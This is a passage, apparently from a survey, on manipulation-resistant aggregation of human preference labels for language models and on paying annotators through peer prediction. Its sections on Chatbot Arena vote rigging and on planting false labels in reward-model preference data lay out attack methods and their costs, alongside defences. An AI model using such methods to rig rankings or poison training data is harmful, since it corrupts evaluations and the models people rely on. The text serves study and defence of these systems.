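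With $\gamma_1 = 1$, a group of 10% can never get more than 10% of the answers, but with $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ it could get 55%. Borda and maximal lotteries violate the condition for every permitted $\gamma_1$, because a group with a bare majority can get its favourite every time. Using a random annotator's favourite satisfies the condition perfectly, but it requires knowing how many people rank each answer first, which pairwise vote shares don't always show.

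Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the vote shares. An answer's group can't be larger than its smallest vote share in any contest. In the running example, that limits A to 40%, B to 60% and C to 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the actual sizes. If B's supporters bury A, the limit for C rises to 40%, so the sizes become uncertain. The limit for B stays at 60%, because its supporters already vote for it in every contest.

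Another option is to train the rule itself to discourage lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work, mostly on auctions, that penalises a rule for its regret, which is the most a participant could gain by misreporting. During training, a search algorithm looks for profitable lies. If it misses the most profitable ones, the finished rule seems safer than it is.

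| Approach | Protection against manipulation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels (Copeland) | Burying has no effect until it changes a majority | Many labels for each pair |
| A random annotator's favourite | Lying never helps | Can miss a compromise that everyone likes |
| Kim and colleagues' method | A group's size limits how often its favourite appears | The majority's favourite may appear only part of the time |
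| Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method | The possible gain shrinks as each person judges more pairs | Strong minority preferences count for little |

The protections in the last three rows come from theorems, not from trials in which real annotators had a reason to lie.

### Vote rigging on a public leaderboard

The most detailed figures on manipulating a Bradley–Terry ranking come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site fits scores to their votes. A high position is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

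*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding the models' names offers little protection, because software can identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95% accuracy for most models tested. The researchers simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard's past votes. The attacker voted only when a chosen model appeared, so most visits to the site produced no vote.

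| Change in the model's rank | Votes needed | Interactions with the site |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in third place was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes. Models near the bottom had far fewer votes, so their positions were easier to change.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy in their own simulation, using about 1.7 million past votes. An attacker who cast 20,000 votes but tried to influence only contests that included the chosen model raised that model by about four places on average. If the attacker also chose sides in contests between other models, the chosen model rose by about ten places. As with burying A beneath C, this works because a result between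 two models in a Bradley–Terry fit can change their positions relative to a third. In one test, adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

The number of votes needed can look much smaller when an analyst knows all the data and picks the most influential votes. Huang and colleagues changed the top model by deleting two of 57,477 real votes. Both were surprising losses by the second-placed model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model on a dataset of the same size by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Nine added votes were enough even when each went to the model with the higher existing score, so an operator could change the leader just by choosing which models to compare.

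These figures measure how fragile the ranking is, not how many votes a real attacker would need, because an attacker can't delete other people's votes or choose which models appear. The top two models were also nearly tied, so swapping them makes little practical difference. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the models' confidence intervals not to overlap in the new order, the number of changes needed rose about thirteenfold on average. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully designed questions and expert judges, were harder to change. Replacing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 judgements.

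### Defences and the operators' replies

The attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* would cost about $440 without any defences, mostly for building the software that recognises models. Logins and limits on votes per account force attackers to obtain more accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per interaction, so moving a model from fifth to first would cost around $450,000. This measure would be less effective if the attacker could recognise a model without new preparation for every prompt.

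Statistical checks on individual accounts catch crude attacks but miss careful ones. In simulations, publishing slightly altered scores helped to expose careful attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes which contradict past results. At its strictest setting, it rejects a vote for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, yet their two best attack strategies still raised the target model by six or seven places. At this setting, the filter would also discard many honest votes, including every minority vote in a contest that honest voters split 75–25.

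Chatbot Arena's operators worked with the first group of researchers. According to a note in the resulting January 2025 paper, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and the operators were adding logins and further tests to exclude bots. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many accounts, as a particular concern. The September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, which makes its initial position more stable but doesn't establish that the votes are honest.

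Developers can also raise a model's score without any false votes by privately testing many versions and publishing only the best, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Critics who complained about this practice put the advantage at more than 100 points. In an undated reply, Arena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. Arena attributed the critics' higher figure to an arbitrary choice in their simulation.

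### Planted labels in preference data

Attackers can also poison a preference dataset by planting false labels in it. Huang and colleagues cite a related case study of careless voting, in which replacing 10% of leaderboard votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In a reward-model dataset, the effect depends heavily on where the false labels go. If an attacker controls 5% of the labels on every pair, an honest 60–40 split becomes 57–43 at worst, and the gap between the fitted scores falls from 0.41 to 0.28. But if only 100 of 100,000 comparisons involve a particular brand, an attacker can add 300 false comparisons about it that make up just 0.3% of the data and outnumber the honest ones about that brand by three to one.

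## Paying annotators by comparison with their peers

Most annotators mainly want a reasonable wage and aren't planting false labels to change the model, so the quality of their work depends on what the developer pays for. Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their judgements compare with their colleagues'. Its crudest form is a bonus for agreement, which rewards conformity, a problem that later versions try to avoid.

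### Flat pay and bonuses for agreement

If a developer pays 50 cents per comparison, an annotator who takes three minutes to read both answers earns $10 an hour, while one who guesses in ten seconds can earn $180.

A bonus for matching a colleague makes random guessing less profitable, because a guesser matches only half the time. But it allows the uninformative equilibrium described earlier, in which everybody ticks the first answer without reading. At a dollar per match, they would each earn a dollar per comparison, while honest contractors who agreed 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, would average 73 cents. The developer can prevent this by showing the answers to each annotator in a different random order, but then everyone could tick the longer answer instead.

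The bonus also discourages honest minority reports. Suppose annotators compare answers from a new model and an old one, and can recognise each model by its style. They know that the new model does better on 90% of prompts, and each of them judges correctly 80% of the time. An annotator who thinks the old model did better on a prompt should still expect a colleague to choose the new model with probability 62%, so answering "new" is more likely to earn the bonus. If everyone reasons this way, the dataset won't show which prompts the new model did worse on, and those may be the ones the developer most wanted to find.

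### From one task to several

In the solution Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the developer converts an annotator's report into a forecast of a colleague's report, then pays for that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of "old" becomes a forecast of a 38% chance that the colleague will say "old", and a report of "new" becomes a forecast of a 22% chance. An annotator who thinks the old model did better believes the chance is 38%. If the payment is one dollar minus the squared error, that annotator earns 76.3 cents on average by reporting "old" and 73.5 cents by reporting "new".

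To calculate these forecasts, the developer has to know how often each model wins and how accurate annotators are. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes this as the method's main requirement. The method also has uninformative equilibria. If everybody always says "new", each person earns 95 cents, compared with an average of 81 cents when everybody is honest. The Bayesian truth serum, covered in the next section, asks annotators for their own forecasts instead of using the developer's.

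In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced a simpler payment rule that gives each annotator several tasks. An annotator earns a bonus for matching a colleague's report on the same prompt and pays an equal penalty if the report matches the colleague's report on a different prompt. The penalty cancels any gain from simply giving a popular reply.

| What the annotator thinks | Report | Chance of a match, same prompt | Chance of a match, other prompt | Average pay, in bonuses |
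|---|---|---|---|---|
| New is better | New | 78% | 74% | +0.04 |
| New is better | Old | 22% | 26% | −0.04 |
| Old is better | New | 62% | 74% | −0.12 |
| Old is better | Old | 38% | 26% | +0.12 |

Annotators now earn more by answering honestly in both cases, and the developer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. If all annotators always say "new", the bonus and the penalty cancel and they earn nothing.

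In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. Their method, correlated agreement, rewards any two answers that occur together more often than by chance. On a scale of preference strength, one annotator's "slightly better" might then count as a match for another's "much better".

These methods assume that the tasks are independent and look alike before anyone has judged them. Chen and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons violate this assumption, because someone who prefers one answer to a second, and the second to a third, will probably prefer the first to the third. As a result, the penalty can leave honest annotators worse off than dishonest ones. In the earlier example, C is answer A with padding, and D has even more padding. Suppose other annotators prefer A to C 80% of the time and A to D 90% of the time. If the developer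 uses the comparison with D as the penalty task, an annotator who honestly reports preferring A to C earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 bonuses on average, while one who falsely reports preferring C earns 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1.

### The bonus–penalty payment

Chen and colleagues choose the bonus and penalty tasks so that the links between comparisons help. Take three answers to one prompt, and three annotators who each judge one pair:

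- Ingrid compares answer 1 with answer 2;
- Jamal compares answer 3 with answer 2;
- Kate compares answer 3 with answer 1.

Write each judgement as $s = 1$ if the annotator prefers the first answer named and $s = -1$ otherwise. The developer pays Ingrid

$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

where $i$, $j$ and $k$ stand for Ingrid, Jamal and Kate. In general, if an annotator compares $a$ with $a'$, the bonus comes from a comparison of some third answer $a''$ with $a'$, and the penalty from a comparison of $a''$ with $a$.

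Suppose Ingrid prefers answer 1, Jamal prefers answer 3 to answer 2, and Kate prefers answer 1 to answer 3. Then $s_i = 1$, $s_j = 1$ and $s_k = -1$, so Ingrid earns $1 + 1 = 2$. The table shows every case.

| Jamal prefers | Kate prefers | Ingrid's pay for choosing 1 | Ingrid's pay for choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 to 3 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
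| 2 to 3 | 3 to 1 | −2 | +2 |

Jamal and Kate never compare answers 1 and 2, but in the top row their choices imply that 1 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 2. Ingrid gains by agreeing with that chain. In the bottom row the chain runs the other way, and in the middle rows there is no chain. Chen and colleagues show that rewarding this agreement is equivalent to testing whether the three judgements fit into a single ranking. If Jamal and Kate are honest, lying can only make Ingrid's judgement more likely to form a cycle with theirs.

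The reward depends on how accurate annotators are. If the answers have a true order and each comparison is correct 80% of the time, then on average honest reporting earns 0.24, random reporting earns nothing, and reporting the opposite of one's judgement loses 0.24. Individual payments have a standard deviation of 1.3, so an honest annotator needs about 120 independent payments before the expected total is two standard deviations above zero.

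### Why honesty pays

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if annotators are more likely than not to prefer answer $x$ to $y$, and also $y$ to $z$, they prefer $x$ to $z$ with a higher probability than either. For example, if the first two probabilities are 60% and 70%, the third must exceed 70%. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition and would predict 78% here.

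Chen and colleagues also assume that no answer starts out as the favourite and that annotators are interchangeable, so each judgement is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Fix the true qualities of the three answers, and let $Q(x,y)$ be the probability that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ minus the probability of the reverse. If answer 1 is really better than answer 2, then answer 3 does better against 2 than against 1, wherever it stands itself:

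- if 3 is the best, it beats 2 more often than it beats 1;
- if 3 is in the middle, it usually beats 2 and usually loses to 1;
- if 3 is the worst, it loses to 2 less often than it loses to 1.

So $Q(3,2) > Q(3,1)$. If answer 2 is really better than answer 1, the inequality is reversed, but $Q(1,2)$ is then negative. Multiplying by $Q(1,2)$ therefore gives the same result in both cases:

$$Q(1,2)\,Q(3,2) > Q(1,2)\,Q(3,1)$$

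Ingrid doesn't know the true qualities, so she averages over them. Because neither answer starts as the favourite, her own preference for answer 1 implies

$$P(s_j = 1 \mid s_i = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathbb{E}[Q(1,2)Q(3,2)]\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathbb{E}[Q(1,2)Q(3,1)]\big) = P(s_k = 1 \mid s_i = 1)$$

Her expected pay for choosing answer 1 is twice the gap between these two probabilities, which is positive. Choosing answer 2 would lose her the same amount on average. The same reasoning applies in reverse if she prefers answer 2, so she earns the most on average by answering honestly when her colleagues do too.

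If everyone ignores their own view and gives the same fixed reply or flips the same coin, Jamal and Kate are equally likely to match Ingrid, so she earns zero on average. If everyone reports the opposite of their view, the products stay the same and so does the pay. No payment can rule out this reversal unless the developer has other information, but a few pairs with an obviously better answer would reveal it. Chen and colleagues prove that there are no other equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, but they don't rule out equilibria in which people use different ones.

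They also prove that the formula is essentially unique. Any payment that depends on three binary reports and makes honesty best whenever $j$ is more likely than $k$ to match $i$ must be this formula times a positive number, plus an amount that $i$'s report can't affect.

The method needs at least three answers to each prompt, so it doesn't suit datasets of isolated pairs. Someone also has to judge the two linking comparisons. Adding the missing comparisons to a list of pairs chosen for another purpose makes the list at most six times longer.

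Weaker forms of transitivity aren't always enough. In an example from the paper, people choose correctly 90% of the time between neighbours in the true order but only 60% of the time between the best and the worst answer. The majority is always right, yet an honest annotator loses 0.21 per comparison on average. Preference data could plausibly contain such cases, because comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself is easier than comparing two answers that take different approaches.

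### The sushi test

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They wanted a group with fairly similar tastes, so the main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than 300 seconds on the task and had mostly lived in Kanto or Shizuoka until the age of 15. For each person, they repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people, took the three comparisons from the stored rankings, and averaged 100 payments.

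With the real rankings, 76.3% of the group had positive average pay. When coin flips replaced everyone's comparisons, about 50% did. Replacing only one person's comparisons also lowered that person's pay.

The average payment for the real rankings was 0.137, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each person's average over 100 payments has a standard error of about the same size, so roughly one honest person in six would average zero or less by chance alone. The actual share was closer to one in four, so some people probably lost because their tastes were unusual. Selecting a similar group did not matter, since 78.5% of all 5,000 people had a positive average and the mean was 0.138. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three in the selected group, which suggests that the payment still works when some sets violate it.

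But the participants in this test were not paid and did not choose what to report. The researchers compared sincere rankings only with random answers, so the result provides little evidence about collusion. If all the participants had agreed to rank sushi by price, each would have earned 0.67 on average, nearly five times what sincere rankings earned.

### Rewarding agreement between rankings

Asking for whole rankings makes a simpler payment possible. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to paying for agreement and show when it works. They compare an annotator's ranking with each peer's, add one point for each pair of answers that both rank in the same order, and subtract one for each pair they rank differently. With four answers there are six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two answers, each annotator gets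 5 − 1 = 4 points. Opposite rankings give −6. Dividing the score by six gives the Kendall tau between the two rankings, so the paper calls this the Kendall tau mechanism.

Paying for agreement failed in the example of the old and new models because annotators knew in advance which one usually won. The new result assumes that they have no such knowledge, so every answer has the same chance of being good before they read it. It also assumes what the paper calls stochastic order consistency, which means that for any two answers, an annotator is always more likely to perceive them in the right order than to have the same impressions with the answers swapped. When both assumptions hold, an annotator who thinks one answer is better should expect any given colleague to agree, whatever else the annotator knows.

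Several standard ranking models satisfy these assumptions, including the Thurstone model, in which each annotator perceives every answer's quality with normally distributed error. Annotators can differ in accuracy, which the bonus–penalty proof doesn't allow.

The guarantee covers more than average pay: if their colleagues are honest, an honest annotator is at least as likely to reach any given score as one who misreports. This matters when a contractor needs a minimum score to keep the job, because someone close to the cut-off might otherwise prefer a lie that lowers their average score but gives them a better chance of passing. The proof corrects a false ranking by swapping neighbouring answers that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time. Each swap changes one comparison, and colleagues are more likely to agree with the corrected version, so no swap lowers the chance of reaching a given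 score.

A plain agreement payment is also less noisy than the bonus–penalty payment. If two people judge the same pair and each is right 80% of the time, honest reporting earns 0.36 points per payment on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93. The expected total is two standard deviations above zero after about 27 payments, compared with about 120 for the bonus–penalty payment. However, the agreement payment requires two people to judge every pair, whereas the bonus–penalty payment works even if nobody repeats a comparison.

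The mechanism also accepts partial rankings, such as picking the best two answers or sorting answers into "accept", "borderline" and "reject". If annotators see different sets of answers, the developer should score each person against one colleague drawn at random. Adding up a person's scores against several colleagues can break the guarantee about thresholds when some colleagues are much more accurate than others.

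In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings had the better odds at every threshold, as the theory predicts. On the sushi data this didn't hold at every threshold, but real rankings still earned more overall than random, reversed or partly shuffled ones. Pay fell steadily as the researchers made more swaps in a person's real ranking.

They then measured sensitivity, which is how much the average payment falls when someone's judgements become noisier, divided by the payment's standard deviation. The Kendall tau mechanism scored highest of the methods tested as the number of items grew. Its advantage may be smaller in typical preference tasks, which have two to nine answers. The test may also understate how well the bonus–penalty payment can perform, because the version used treated pairs of items as independent tasks, an assumption *Carrot and Stick* set out to avoid.

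### Colluding on an easy cue

If all annotators submit the same fixed ranking, they agree on every pair and earn the maximum payment. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends giving each annotator the answers in a different order, with the wording slightly changed, so that they can't coordinate on a plan such as "put the third answer first". The paper proves that among strategies that ignore labels and positions, honest ranking and its exact reversal pay the most. The drawback of changing the wording is that annotators judge slightly different texts.

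Even when the answers are shuffled, annotators can match each other by ranking them by length. With four answers and the 72.6% agreement rate of the InstructGPT contractors, annotators would earn about 2.7 points per colleague by ranking honestly, but 6 if they all ranked by length. The bonus–penalty payment has the same weakness. Honest annotators whose comparisons are right 80% of the time average 0.24, while annotators who all choose the longer answer average 0.67. They can do this without talking to each other, because length is an obvious shortcut and anyone who expects others to use it does best by using it too.

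These examples don't contradict the theorems, which cover only how annotators use their opinions of the answers' quality and leave out other features that everyone can see. The researchers call such features "cheap signals" and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of reading them. They accept that their mechanism works less well in such cases.

The developer can reduce the problem by pairing answers of similar length, or by adding pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better and penalising annotators who get them wrong. The second method reintroduces some expert checking, but only a few pairs are needed because someone who always chooses the longer answer would fail nearly all of them.

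### Paying for effort

Even without collusion, annotators have to earn enough extra from honest reporting to cover the time it takes. In the earlier example, careful reading takes 170 seconds longer than guessing, which is worth 47 cents at $10 an hour. Suppose each annotator has a fixed number of comparisons to do and is right 80% of the time after reading. Honest reporting then has to pay at least 47 cents more than random reporting.

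| Payment | Average gain from reading, in units | Size of a unit needed | Average cost per comparison if pay is never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus–penalty | 0.24 | $1.97 | $4.41 |
| Agreement on the same pair | 0.36 | $1.31 | $1.78 |

Both cost far more than the original 50 cents. Much of the money goes on the constant that keeps every payment at zero or above. For the bonus–penalty payment, this constant has to be two units (*Carrot and Stick* suggests one, but then the lowest payment would still be −1). It would be cheaper to total the bonuses and penalties over a batch before paying. Over 100 comparisons, an honest annotator's total would be negative only about 3% of the time, so the developer could add a much smaller constant and guarantee a minimum payment for the batch.

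*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) uses simulations to find a similar cost, the smallest payment that induces a given level of effort. The cheapest method was enforced agreement, which requires everyone to use each reply a set number of times and then pays for matches. With two possible replies, it was also the most sensitive method in its class, except when both replies were about equally common. This exception applies when annotators compare two answers shown in random order, because "first" and "second" are then each right about half the time.

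The developer can also skip colleagues and check annotators individually. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If an expert judges the same comparisons, the chance of agreement is

$$\frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is near 1 if most comparisons have a clear winner in both people's eyes and near 0 if most are close. Suppose opinion splits 75–25 on every pair and the expert is a typical member of the population. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.25. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 60%. Telling these two people apart by two standard errors takes about 1,500 checks.

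Liu and colleagues calculated how many expert checks would be needed on four preference datasets in the best case, where the expert knows exactly how the population would split. On three of them, reasonably low error rates still required 100 to 500 checks per annotator. For an annotator who produces 1,000 judgements a week, a weekly assessment would mean redoing 10% to 50% of the work.

They propose asking the same annotator twice instead. If a careful annotator's choices differ with probability $\delta/2$, the chance of agreement is

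$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the two annotators above would repeat their choices 95% and 86% of the time, and about 60 repeats would be enough to tell them apart. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all careful, $\delta$ was 0.64, and telling the two annotators apart would take about 700 repeats. That is still fewer than with the expert, but the advantage is much smaller than it would be with the small $\delta$ that Liu and colleagues assume.

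Paying for consistency also rewards shortcuts. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated, and so would score 100%, compared with 95% for the careful annotator.

Liu and colleagues compare two contracts for turning such checks into pay. One pays a fixed bonus if the agreement rate passes a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to the rate. They measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort directly. With $n$ checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the threshold bonus and to $1/n$ under proportional pay, a rate no contract can improve on. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to a little under half with the bonus and to a quarter with proportional pay.

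This reverses an earlier result by Frick and colleagues (2023), who found that threshold bonuses were better when workers could choose between only a few levels of effort. Annotators can cut their effort by any amount, such as by skimming the last paragraph of each answer, so Liu and colleagues' assumption seems to fit annotation better.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan present a research plan for covering effort and honesty in one model, using the assumptions behind ordinary reward-model fitting. They propose a method called Acyclic Peer Agreement, and "hope to prove" that it has the three properties they say a payment should have, which concern uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort.

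### Evidence from paid participants

None of the experiments described above paid people for their reports. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams did pay participants in a 2014 peer prediction experiment, and reportedly found that they moved to uninformative equilibria. This is evidence against assuming that people will settle on a truthful equilibrium just because one exists, though the experiment predates the bonus–penalty payment for comparisons and the Kendall tau mechanism and so didn't test either directly.

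*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people, so its results are evidence about models rather than human annotators. Unlike a model in training, annotators have to decide whether a bonus is worth the extra reading time, and they can discuss the payment formula with each other.

A developer could run a small trial before using either payment on a whole dataset. One group of annotators would receive flat pay and another the peer payment, and both would judge some pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. If the second group chose the longer answer more often, the peer payment would be making their judgements worse.

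### Divided groups

Both payments are designed for annotators who are noisy observers of the same thing, but the five who judged the cough answers are not. Three of them rank the answers B > A > C and two rank them A > C > B. Suppose they belong to a large population with the same split, and everyone knows the split. The table shows what the bonus–penalty payment would reward if everyone else reports honestly.

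| Comparison | Honest votes | Report that pays more | Average pay for that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% for B | A | +0.8 |
| A or C | 100% for A | Neither | 0 |
| B or C | 60% for B | B | +1.2 |

When someone compares A with B, the payment depends on how A and B each compare with C. Nobody prefers C to A, but 40% prefer C to B, so choosing A pays. The 60% who prefer B lose 0.8 if they report that preference and would gain 0.8 if they falsely reported preferring A. The same evidence lets A win the Borda count, but paying this way would also remove the majority for B from the data.

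The Kendall tau mechanism instead gives the minority an incentive to misreport. If it compares each of the five annotators' rankings with the other four, an honest supporter of A gets 3 points from the other A supporter and −1 from each of the three B supporters, for a total of 0. Copying the B supporters' ranking would earn 8.

These incentives arise only if people know that opinion is divided and which side is larger. Someone with no idea what others think can reasonably treat their own taste as a clue to everyone else's, so answering honestly may still earn them more. But annotators who work on a project for months are likely to learn what their colleagues prefer. *Carrot and Stick* acknowledges that its assumptions can fail for polarised questions such as political opinions, and gives the example of phone buyers who want either the newest features or a low price.

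The paper's extension to social networks suggests a partial remedy. It pays people for matching a friend and penalises them for matching someone who isn't a friend, since friends tend to have similar tastes. On data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, where the judgement was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, 76% of users had a positive payment and the average payment was 0.37. For the Beatles, the figures were 68.5% and 0.137. A developer could similarly reward annotators for matching someone with similar tastes and penalise them for matching someone with different tastes, but would first need reliable information about whose tastes are similar. If that information came from the same annotators' earlier reports, they could misreport early on to be placed in a group that suits them.

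### Annotators who care about the result

These theorems also assume that annotators care only about their pay. *Carrot and Stick* explicitly excludes people who want to distort the ranking or lower someone else's reward. Such people can still lie if they accept lower pay. Under agreement pay, with the $1.31 unit from the table on effort, an annotator whose colleagues are honest loses an average of 94 cents for each honest judgement they reverse. A company that wanted to reverse 300 comparisons involving a rival's brand would lose about $280, which is unlikely to deter it.

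Attackers lose no money by lying if there are enough of them. In the earlier example of planted labels, 300 false comparisons about a brand outnumbered 100 honest ones. If the developer scores each report against another one about the same brand, an attacker's report is paired with a fellow attacker's about three-quarters of the time, and those two always agree. An honest annotator who likes the brand disagrees with about three-quarters of the reports, so the developer pays the attackers more than the honest annotators.

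## Asking annotators to predict what others will say

Paying annotators to agree with each other rewards shared mistakes as much as shared insights, so an annotator who knows better than most colleagues may earn more by hiding it. A developer can avoid this problem by also asking each annotator to predict how the others will answer. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT used these predictions to set payments in a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses them to choose which answer to accept.

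The earlier question about whether geocaching rules allow people to bury a cache illustrates both. Suppose a fluent answer says yes and a clumsy one correctly says no. Suppose also that 60% of annotators choose the fluent answer, but on average they predict that 75% will.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The truth serum gives each annotator one score for their answer and another for their prediction. Let $x_j$ be the share of annotators who choose answer $j$, and $y_j$ the share that this annotator predicted. An annotator who chooses answer $k$ earns

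$$\log\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \sum_j x_j \log\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second is a proper scoring rule, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose annotators who choose the fluent answer predict that 80% will choose it, and those who choose the clumsy one predict that 67.5% will choose the fluent answer. Across all annotators, these predictions average 75%. The geometric means of the predicted shares are 74.7% for the fluent answer and 24.3% for the clumsy one.

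| Answer chosen | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent (60%) | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| Clumsy (40%) | +0.50 | −0.01 | +0.49 |

At a dollar per unit, each supporter of the fluent answer loses 32 cents and each supporter of the clumsy one gains 49 cents. The gains and losses cancel out across the group, so the developer also has to pay a flat fee.

Annotators benefit from answering honestly because people treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose annotators know that 90% of them choose a fluent answer when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. They also know that, before anyone reads the answers, the fluent one has a 4 in 7 chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, someone who prefers the fluent answer then puts that chance at 2 in 3, and someone who prefers the clumsy answer puts it at 1 in 4. These beliefs lead to the predictions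 that 80% and 67.5% of annotators, respectively, will choose the fluent answer. Each side expects its own answer to be more common than the other side does, so each should think that the group has underestimated how common its answer is.

| What the annotator thinks | Average answer score for reporting "fluent" | For reporting "clumsy" |
|---|---|---|
| The fluent answer is right | +0.02 | −0.33 |
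| The clumsy answer is right | −0.13 | +0.19 |

Under a simple agreement bonus, an annotator who preferred the clumsy answer would earn more by reporting the fluent one.

The developer doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, but the theory assumes that annotators share them and that the group is large. When only five people judge a pair, one reply moves the shares by 20 percentage points, and a single prediction of 0% makes the formula undefined.

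The payment also rewards effort weakly. In this example, reading the answers raises an annotator's expected score by only about 0.08 compared with choosing the fluent answer without reading. Each point of score would have to be worth almost $6 to cover the 47 cents of reading time from the previous section. If all annotators choose the longer answer and predict that everyone will, they each score zero, the same as the average for honest annotators.

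### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The surprisingly popular rule uses the same two questions but picks the answer that annotators choose more often than they predicted. The clumsy answer gets 40% of the votes when annotators predicted 25%, so it wins even though most of them chose the other answer.

In the example, 90% of annotators choose the fluent answer if it is right, and 60% do if it is wrong. Annotators are unsure which is the case, so their average prediction falls between the two. If the fluent answer is right, its 90% share is higher than predicted. If it is wrong, the other answer's 40% share is higher than predicted, because annotators expected more than 60% to choose the fluent one. The right answer therefore exceeds its predicted share in both cases, even though a majority vote would always choose the fluent answer.

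Prelec and colleagues give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered.

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict what others will say. Prelec and colleagues prove this with idealised versions of two questions that receive the same votes, with the same levels of confidence, but have opposite right answers.

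| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right. The predictions differ because people expect a yes vote on Philadelphia whether or not it is correct.

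The rule picks an informed minority's answer only if its members realise that others are likely to miss the false claim they spotted. Suppose the annotators who choose the clumsy answer think the mistake is obvious and predict that only 20% will choose the fluent one. If the fluent answer's supporters still predict 80%, the average prediction falls to 56%. The fluent answer's actual share is 60%, so it counts as surprisingly popular and the rule wrongly picks it.

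Lazy predictions do less damage. If some annotators predict an even split, the average prediction moves towards 50% and the rule works more like a majority vote. In the geocaching example, the rule would still choose the clumsy answer unless more than 60% of annotators on each side predicted an even split.

### Results on single questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on the state capitals.

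The artworks show how a majority of informed people can still be wrong. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the panel's majority got such works right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

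On general knowledge questions, the rule made only 14% fewer errors than majority voting. This was the only study that recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, so its participants were probably the most like contract annotators. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of its questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Because predictions were so close to an even split, the rule rarely disagreed with the majority.

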